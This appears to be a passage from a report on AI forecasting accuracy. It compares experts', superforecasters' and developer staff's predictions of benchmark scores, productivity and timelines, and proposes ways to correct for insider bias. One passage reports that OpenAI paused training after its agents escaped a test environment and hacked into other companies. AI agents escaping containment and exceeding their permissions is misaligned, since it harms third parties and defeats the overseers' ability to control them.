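In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of the 38 were about AI test results, and the table shows the average probability that each group gave the actual outcome.

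| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four mistakes are not fully independent. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have been wrong four times.

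The experts' forecasts about AI were closer than the superforecasters', but not necessarily because the experts knew more. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

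Specialists in each field forecast faster progress than generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results. It would also make an AI developer's staff look well informed for as long as AI kept advancing quickly.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the questions each group was qualified to answer. On average, individuals in both groups were no more accurate than forecasts made by assuming no change or by extending the current trend.

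### Later benchmark forecasts

Outsiders did much better in a survey of forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Quantity | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
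| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

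On the four tests scored as percentages, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average, mostly because of Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

The respondents weren't typical outsiders. Almost three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this made more aggressive forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate.

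The expert panel described earlier, which is more senior and more cautious, did worse. In 2025, its median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2030 was 75%. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The experts were forecasting a slightly different score, because their question was about the easier tiers and FrontierMath's makers have since corrected many of the problems. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems is unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones, so the panel's median forecast was probably at least four years too late.

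The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026, but GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the panel's forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the question's rules mean the 2026 answer can't now be lower than 33%.

The score is weaker evidence of ability than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The question also counts the best score by any model, so one lucky run can decide the outcome, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

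Forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, are harder to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes one outside forecaster's predictions from mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the horizon at 50% success already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. At first she thought AI had proved her wrong, but she later decided the case was more ambiguous.

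The median expert on the panel expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, and that forecast is still open. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which would take only a year at the recent rate of one every four months. METR has said that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it may never be clear whether forecasts of longer horizons for 2026 or 2027 were right.

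### METR's trial of coding tools

Outsiders made their clearest overestimate when forecasting how much AI would help experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools on that task, and measured:

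change in time = average time with AI ÷ average time without AI − 1

After an adjustment for difficulty, tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers and both groups of experts had, on average, expected AI to save time.

| Forecaster | People | Average estimate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | 16 | −24% | 43 |
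| Programmers, after the study | 16 | −20% | 39 |
| Economists | 34 | −39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | 54 | −38% | 57 |

None of the 54 machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, and the most pessimistic predicted no change. Researchers had told the experts about the projects and the trial's design, and had offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, so neither ignorance of the setting nor a wish to promote AI is a good explanation for their forecasts.

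The programmers' forecasts did contain useful information. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the programmers' forecast times and their actual times. On the tasks where the programmers expected AI to help most, it didn't slow them down. Like the baseball fans, they were better at ranking than at judging the overall level.

The trial covered an unusual kind of work. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better tools might reverse the result even on projects like these.

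A second experiment, begun in August 2025, suggests that better AI tools may save programmers time. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours if AI could finish it in two. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most.

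If the true effect by late 2025 was a saving of 18% or more, the programmers' original forecast of 24% was perhaps less than a year early. The size of an overestimate depends on when someone checks the forecast, as it did with Amodei's forecast about code.

Asking people how much AI helps them won't settle how much it does, because the programmers in the first trial still mistakenly believed after finishing that it had saved them 20% of their time. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests that they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, knowing about a past error may be enough to make people more cautious.

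### AI 2027 graded by its authors

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in mid-2024 after a dramatic split, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Another author, Eli Lifland, is a highly ranked forecaster.

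The AI 2027 forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 by dividing actual progress by forecast progress. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the forecast pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

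The AI Futures Project's overall figure of about 65% depends on how it combined the results. It averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figure, which makes its self-grading more credible.

A pace of 65% delays later events more than earlier ones. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, so the takeover of AI research would start in late 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months after publication, so the takeover would end in mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power to slow, which moves the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

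The AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research when it published its forecast. It explained in a reply to a reader that METR's trial hadn't come out yet, and that it now estimates about the same speedup for late 2025 as it had originally assumed for early 2025.

### Test scores and usefulness

Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores, but their largest errors about AI's effects on work have been overestimates. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly observes that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict.

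There is stronger evidence that outside forecasters underestimate test scores than that they overestimate usefulness. Several groups underestimated test scores between 2021 and 2025, although both AI 2027 and the 2025 survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence about usefulness comes mainly from one trial with 16 programmers. AI 2027's overestimate of research speed is barely independent evidence, since its forecasters revised their figure partly because of that trial.

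Revenue is an exception. The three companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast, but customers should have spent less than forecast if AI were less useful than outsiders expected. An outdated starting figure explains only some of the error. The two largest companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was really about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Customers may be paying for benefits they expect but haven't yet received, as the programmers in METR's trial might have done. AI may also be useful in many kinds of work that nobody has tested in a randomised trial.

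### Company staff in the scored forecasts

None of these scored datasets reports company staff separately. METR's trial comes closest, because its machine-learning experts included staff of leading AI companies as well as university researchers, while its economists were mostly academics. The two groups' average forecasts differed by less than one percentage point, so the company staff can't have been much more optimistic than everyone else unless the academics in their group were unusually cautious.

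Staff with the most relevant knowledge may also stay out of such contests. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament commented on Steinhardt's second article that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before it was public. Another reader thought he should have used what he knew, since the goal was an accurate forecast. A third replied that people who learn a company's secrets have a duty to keep them. If most insiders agree with the third reader, scored forecasts will understate how much insiders know.

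*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Employees of AI developers would be grouped with other machine-learning researchers, so they would have no separate record.

METR could start with the forecasts it already has from 54 machine-learning experts, comparing those who work for AI companies with those who don't. If half of them worked for AI companies, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, based on the spread of their answers. The comparison would probably detect a gap of 20 points but could easily miss a gap of 10.

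## Why a developer's forecast may differ from an outsider's, and how to adjust it

Nobody has scored enough forecasts by AI developers' staff to measure their bias, so anyone using those forecasts has to decide on other grounds how far to trust them. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that insiders deserve no special trust. Journalists had just reported that three leading developers were having trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had given assurances that larger models would keep improving for a few more years, but some now said progress would have to come from elsewhere. Narayanan and colleagues took the sudden change as proof that insiders had been guessing like everyone else.

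### What staff know that outsiders don't

A developer's staff see its models before release. Narayanan and colleagues think this puts staff at most a few months ahead of outsiders, because several companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models and methods. A three-month lead is 8% of a three-year forecast but half of a six-month one. This argument against deferring to a chief executive is therefore much stronger for forecasts of when AGI will arrive than for forecasts about the company's next model.

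But a great deal can change in a few months. Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying the latest coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Anyone who used those models before their release had the chance to change their mind sooner.

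Developers keep some inside information secret even after a release. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. It quotes Anthropic as saying that earlier AI models had given little help with the research behind the jump. This matters for forecasting because more such advances might follow quickly if AI had produced this one. But Anthropic said it couldn't publish its most direct evidence and had shown further details only to outside reviewers.

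Inside information can also be wrong. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt questioned this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. A commenter on LessWrong replied that better evidence would probably reveal more about Anthropic's processes than the company would like, and that Greenblatt might not believe any figure it gave. Both points are reasonable, but METR's trial has already shown how unreliable such self-estimates can be.

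### How far the case against insiders goes

Narayanan and colleagues also reject the idea that staff forecast better because they are experts. They argue that universities have just as much expertise and that extending a trend doesn't take much of it. They add that business and social conditions, which engineers tend to neglect, matter at least as much as the technology. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives some support to their view, since its individual experts did no better on average than simple extrapolation.

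Later evidence went against people who had expected a slowdown. According to Wiblin, Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did in the two years before, though he adds that other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration. The industry was therefore about right that progress would continue, even if it came partly from a different technique. Narayanan and colleagues had also expected rapid gains, from letting models compute for longer before answering, and had called it premature to declare the old approach dead. In their essay they argue against deferring to insiders, but they don't show that outsiders forecast better, and outsiders' forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low.

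In an online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant thought it reasonable to ask carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. Another objected that carmakers have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning government support. The first reply to this objection was that one should neither defer to the industry completely nor ignore it. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much weight to give the industry's forecasts, which only a record of past errors can settle. Guesses about motives are a poor substitute because they can justify almost any adjustment.

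### Who goes to work on AGI

The clearest sign of selection comes from an old analysis, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (2020), which grouped public predictions of human-level AI made since 2000 by the forecaster's occupation. The median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The predictions were made over at least 12 years, so some forecasters had seen more progress than others.

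AI Impacts points out that such a gap can arise simply from who enters the field, even if no one changes their mind or has an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose people's estimates of the date are right on average, but individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. If only the 10% of people with the earliest dates enter the field, their estimates will be about 17.5 years too early on average. If the earlier half enter, the figure is 8 years.

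Better information could also explain the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and the gap alone doesn't show whether information or selection caused it. The industry employees on the expert panel described earlier forecast about as much progress as economists did, which suggests that selection is weak in the AI industry as a whole. It may still be strong at the few companies founded to build AGI, which had few staff on the panel.

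Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still expects fast progress. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that his median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His salary no longer depends on OpenAI, so selection is a more natural explanation for his forecast than incentives. But he is one person, and he is now known for forecasting early dates.

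### Money and regulation

Narayanan and colleagues use Ilya Sutskever as an example of the incentive problem. While he was at OpenAI and the company needed to raise money, he had a reason to say that bigger models would keep getting better. After founding a start-up with far less money for computing power, he began saying that the industry needed new ideas. This fits their argument, but the evidence changed at about the same time as his incentives. Other developers were reporting disappointing results from larger models, which might have changed an honest researcher's mind too.

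Critics made a similar charge in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced preliminary filings to go public. Around the same time, both warned about AI systems that design their successors, and OpenAI predicted such systems by March 2028. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said that talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would sideline its competitors.

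Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Bloomberg (2026) that the company says these things because the world needs to know the truth. He would presumably say so whatever the reason, so the dates of a company's statements are more informative than its explanation for them. The Star notes that OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority able to limit the growth of AI capabilities, so the share sale can't be the only reason for its position. The sale could still have influenced when and how forcefully OpenAI repeated it.

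Even a proven commercial motive wouldn't show that a forecast was wrong. A company that profits from predicting fast progress will predict it whether or not it is coming, so its prediction is weak evidence either way. Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of what it believes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training in July after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The pause suggests that OpenAI's leaders were sincerely worried about losing control of their systems, but it is much weaker evidence of when they expect AGI.

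### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such progress, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

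On the first day the letter had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The headcounts come from LinkedIn, and the DeepMind figure is probably too high because it seems to count signatories from all of Google as a share of DeepMind's staff alone.

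Simple wishful thinking would lead people who dread fast progress to expect slow progress, so it can't explain why several signatories dread fast progress and still expect it. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. thezvi also quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

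It may still explain other people's forecasts. About 96% of the staff in that estimate hadn't signed by the first evening, and those who expected slow progress had little reason to. People could also sign without being afraid. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't consider the current pace dangerous. Someone can hope for rapid progress and still want to be able to slow it down. Staff may also want to believe that their work is historically important, which would favour early forecasts even among those who are afraid.

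The letter is weaker evidence about commercial motives. A company gives up almost nothing by asking a government to develop tools, and any eventual limit would bind its rivals as well. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objects in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that the companies could simply stop. Others suspect established companies of trying to keep newcomers out, which The Next Web calls "a charge, not a proven motive". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. The 267 people who signed anonymously can't have been seeking personal publicity, though they may own shares.

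Sinofsky's objection overlooks the signatories' own explanation, that a company will be overtaken if it stops alone. This reasoning is consistent with sincere fear, but it also gives them an excuse to continue. We can't tell from the letter whether the fear or the excuse matters more to them.

The letter gives no forecast that anyone could score, but a few signatories added their own. Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years (2029 to 2036), which is less aggressive than what Amodei has said in public. Two Google researchers instead wrote comments suggesting that they had underestimated progress. Stephanie Chan said progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions, and Matthew Rahtz called the recent pace a shock even after three years of testing AI capabilities. People disappointed by progress were unlikely to comment on this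 letter, so these two comments don't show that staff usually underestimate progress.

### What staff see every day

The comments also give some direct evidence of what developers' employees pay attention to. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but now he instructs Claude, which also runs his experiments. He expects the trend to continue, possibly until AI development needs almost no human input. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, described models taking over more of his team's work every month.

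Both extrapolated from work that suits AI unusually well. Wiblin explains that developers can check automatically whether code works, which lets them train models on vast numbers of attempts. They have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because programmers are expensive and because they want to automate their own research. AI systems have had more trouble with messier work, such as running a real shop and a café. An engineer who judges AI by her own job will therefore tend to overestimate it elsewhere.

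Working with computers all day may make developers' staff more optimistic about AI, but no study has measured how much it changes their forecasts. It would raise their forecasts of AI's usefulness more than their forecasts of its test scores. Outsiders have overestimated AI in roughly the same way, and many of them also work with computers all day, so the same explanation may apply to them.

### Correcting with a fixed total

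The deflation used for baseball projections also works for AI developers' forecasts of market share. Suppose staff at the only five companies in a market forecast their own company's share of next year's revenue, and their answers are 45%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 10%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 32%, 29%, 21%, 11% and 7%, which add up to 100%. The method works equally well for forecasts of the probability that their own company will have the top-ranked model.

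Progress in AI has no such total, but it does have ceilings. A test score can't exceed 100%, and a company can't earn more than the world economy produces. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028. An analyst can use a ceiling like this to rule out a wild extrapolation, but not to decide whether a forecast of $200 billion should be $150 billion.

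### Correcting with past errors

Subtracting a group's average past error works for any kind of forecast if there is a record to calculate the error from. There is barely any such record for developers' public predictions, because few have come due and their wording is vague. Narayanan and colleagues suggested systematically analyzing everything that prominent insiders had predicted about AI over ten years. That would help, though someone would still have to decide what each prediction meant.

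The record must also include failures as reliably as successes. Suppose forecasters in 2025 expected ten milestones to arrive in 2030. At the end of 2026, only the milestones that arrived early have known dates. Scoring only those would make the forecasters look too cautious, even if the rest don't arrive until 2040. The fair method is to wait for the deadline and then score all ten. For the same reason, the expert panel's underestimates for 2030 are already starting to appear, but its overestimates can't appear yet.

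### Release dates from staff, performance from outsiders

Baseball analysts can use forecasts from a team's own fans for how much its players will play, and forecasts from everyone else for how well they will play. AI forecasters could similarly ask a developer's staff when a model will come out and ask outsiders how good it will be. Suppose the best score on a test is 50, outsiders expect a company's next model to score 60, and staff give a 70% chance that it will be out by December. The expected best score in December is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57.

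A developer's staff probably know best whether a release is planned for next week, but their forecasts of dates for next year may need more correction than their forecasts of scores. Google's staff were most optimistic about finishing projects on time, whereas OpenAI used smaller models to predict one measure of GPT-4's performance very accurately.

Release dates and performance are also related. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that developers may have held back some large models because they were barely better than existing ones, or spent longer trying to improve them. If weak models tend to come out late, those released on time will be better than average. Outsiders should therefore forecast how good the model will be if it comes out by a given date, such as December, rather than whenever it comes out.

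### Following people who join or leave

Comparing people's forecasts before and after they join a developer would remove the effect of selection. But everyone's forecasts change with the news, so the analyst also needs people who didn't change jobs:

effect of joining = change among joiners − change among people who stayed outside

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who joined a developer moved their median date for some milestone from 2034 to 2031 over a year, while similar people who stayed outside moved theirs from 2035 to 2033. Joining would then account for only one year of the joiners' three-year shift. The comparison with outsiders is necessary because forecasts also change for other reasons. Neither Karpathy nor Kokotajlo had just joined a developer when Karpathy reversed his view and Kokotajlo shortened his timelines.

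The one-year effect could still reflect knowledge rather than bias. Forecasts by people who leave developers may help to separate the two. Someone who exaggerated to please her employer can stop the day she leaves, unless she still holds shares, but her inside knowledge goes out of date more slowly. A sudden change in leavers' forecasts would therefore suggest that incentives had influenced them, while a gradual return to outsiders' views would suggest that inside information had. Some people leave because their views have already changed, so the record of their forecasts has to start well before they resign.

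### Forecasts that assume no delay

Engineers often forecast how long something will take if nothing goes wrong. Such forecasts will be too early on average because they leave out setbacks.

In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says that a fully detailed scenario is much less likely to come true than a single specific claim. If a scenario depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance. The date in such a scenario may be the one the forecaster considers most likely and still be earlier than the average of all the dates they consider possible, weighted by likelihood.

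Forecasters can avoid the confusion by giving the date they expect without a delay, the chance of a delay and its likely length. They should also say beforehand which delays would void the forecast. If governments agree to slow AI development, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want them to be able to do, a forecast made on the stated assumption of no such agreement should be void. If the forecaster mentions that assumption only after missing the date, the forecast should still count as a miss.

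### A worked example

The procedure for a test score starts with two forecasts and each group's past errors. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Developers' staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score | 80 | 60 |
| Average error on 20 past forecasts | 4 points too high | 10 points too low |
| Corrected forecast | 76 | 70 |
| Standard deviation of past errors | 8 | 10 |

The two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the same surprises affect both. The error variances are 8² = 64 and 10² = 100, and the covariance is 0.5 × 8 × 10 = 40. The formula used earlier for baseball projections gives the staff's corrected forecast this weight:

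(100 − 40) ÷ (64 + 100 − 2 × 40) = 0.71

The outsiders' forecast gets the remaining weight of 0.29, so the combined estimate is 0.71 × 76 + 0.29 × 70, or about 74. Correcting only the staff forecast and then averaging the two forecasts equally would have given 68. Correcting only the staff forecast makes the combined estimate worse in this example because the outsiders have the larger bias.

The variance of the combined error is:

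(64 × 100 − 40²) ÷ (64 + 100 − 2 × 40) = 57

The average past errors are uncertain because they come from only 20 forecasts. This adds 57 ÷ 20, or about 3, to the variance, for a total of 60 and a standard deviation of 7.7 points. An 80% interval runs from about 64 to 85. That still includes the staff's original forecast of 80, so even a useful correction can leave their forecast quite plausible.

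The interval assumes that the biases stay the same. If the bias left in the combined estimate varies between periods with a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval widens to roughly 59 to 89. In Google's internal markets, the optimism of 2005 had nearly vanished by 2006, which is a reason to prefer the wider interval.

The choice of outsiders also matters, because their forecasts can differ widely. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the first expert panel surveys, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, the median superforecaster 8%, and the public 12%. An analyst should choose the group before seeing its forecast, and use past errors from the same group.

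### A record that would measure the bias

Murphy and colleagues run an expert panel that collects precise forecasts each month from industry staff and others. With several changes, such a panel could measure affiliation bias and distinguish between some of its causes.

Researchers would survey random samples of staff at each leading developer and record who declined to take part. They would also recruit people with job offers from those companies before they start, and keep surveying them whether or not they accept. Everyone would forecast the same events. Some questions would cover general progress. Others would be matching pairs about rival companies, such as the chance that OpenAI's next model and Anthropic's next model will each pass a given score, to measure own-team bias separately.

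An independent body would keep the forecasts sealed until the deadline, so that staff could use unpublished results without revealing them to competitors. Staff would mark the forecasts that relied on such results. Companies would have to agree to this. Some might, given that Anthropic is willing to show outside reviewers details it won't publish.

Researchers can randomly assign who will see a forecast, although they can't randomly assign people to employers. They would tell half the staff that their answers will appear under their names, and the other half that nobody at their company will see their answers. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would measure the effect of incentives on public statements. Researchers would also ask everyone which outcome they hope for, ideally weeks before asking for a forecast, to avoid the problem in the football study, where fans rated their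 desire just after making a prediction.

When estimating a group's bias, the number of questions matters more than the number of forecasters, because an unexpected outcome affects everyone's error on that question. If a group's average error varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating its bias to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 × 20 ÷ 5)² = 61 independent questions. The gap between staff and outsiders is easier to measure, because the outcome cancels out when one group's error is subtracted from the other's. If the gap varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, 10 questions are enough for the same precision.

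At the current panel's rate of five or six questions a month, researchers could measure the gap between the two groups' forecasts in about two months. Asking 61 questions would take about 11 months, and if each had a deadline a year ahead, researchers could first estimate which group was biased after about two years. It would take longer if the questions covered related milestones, because errors in those forecasts tend to be correlated.
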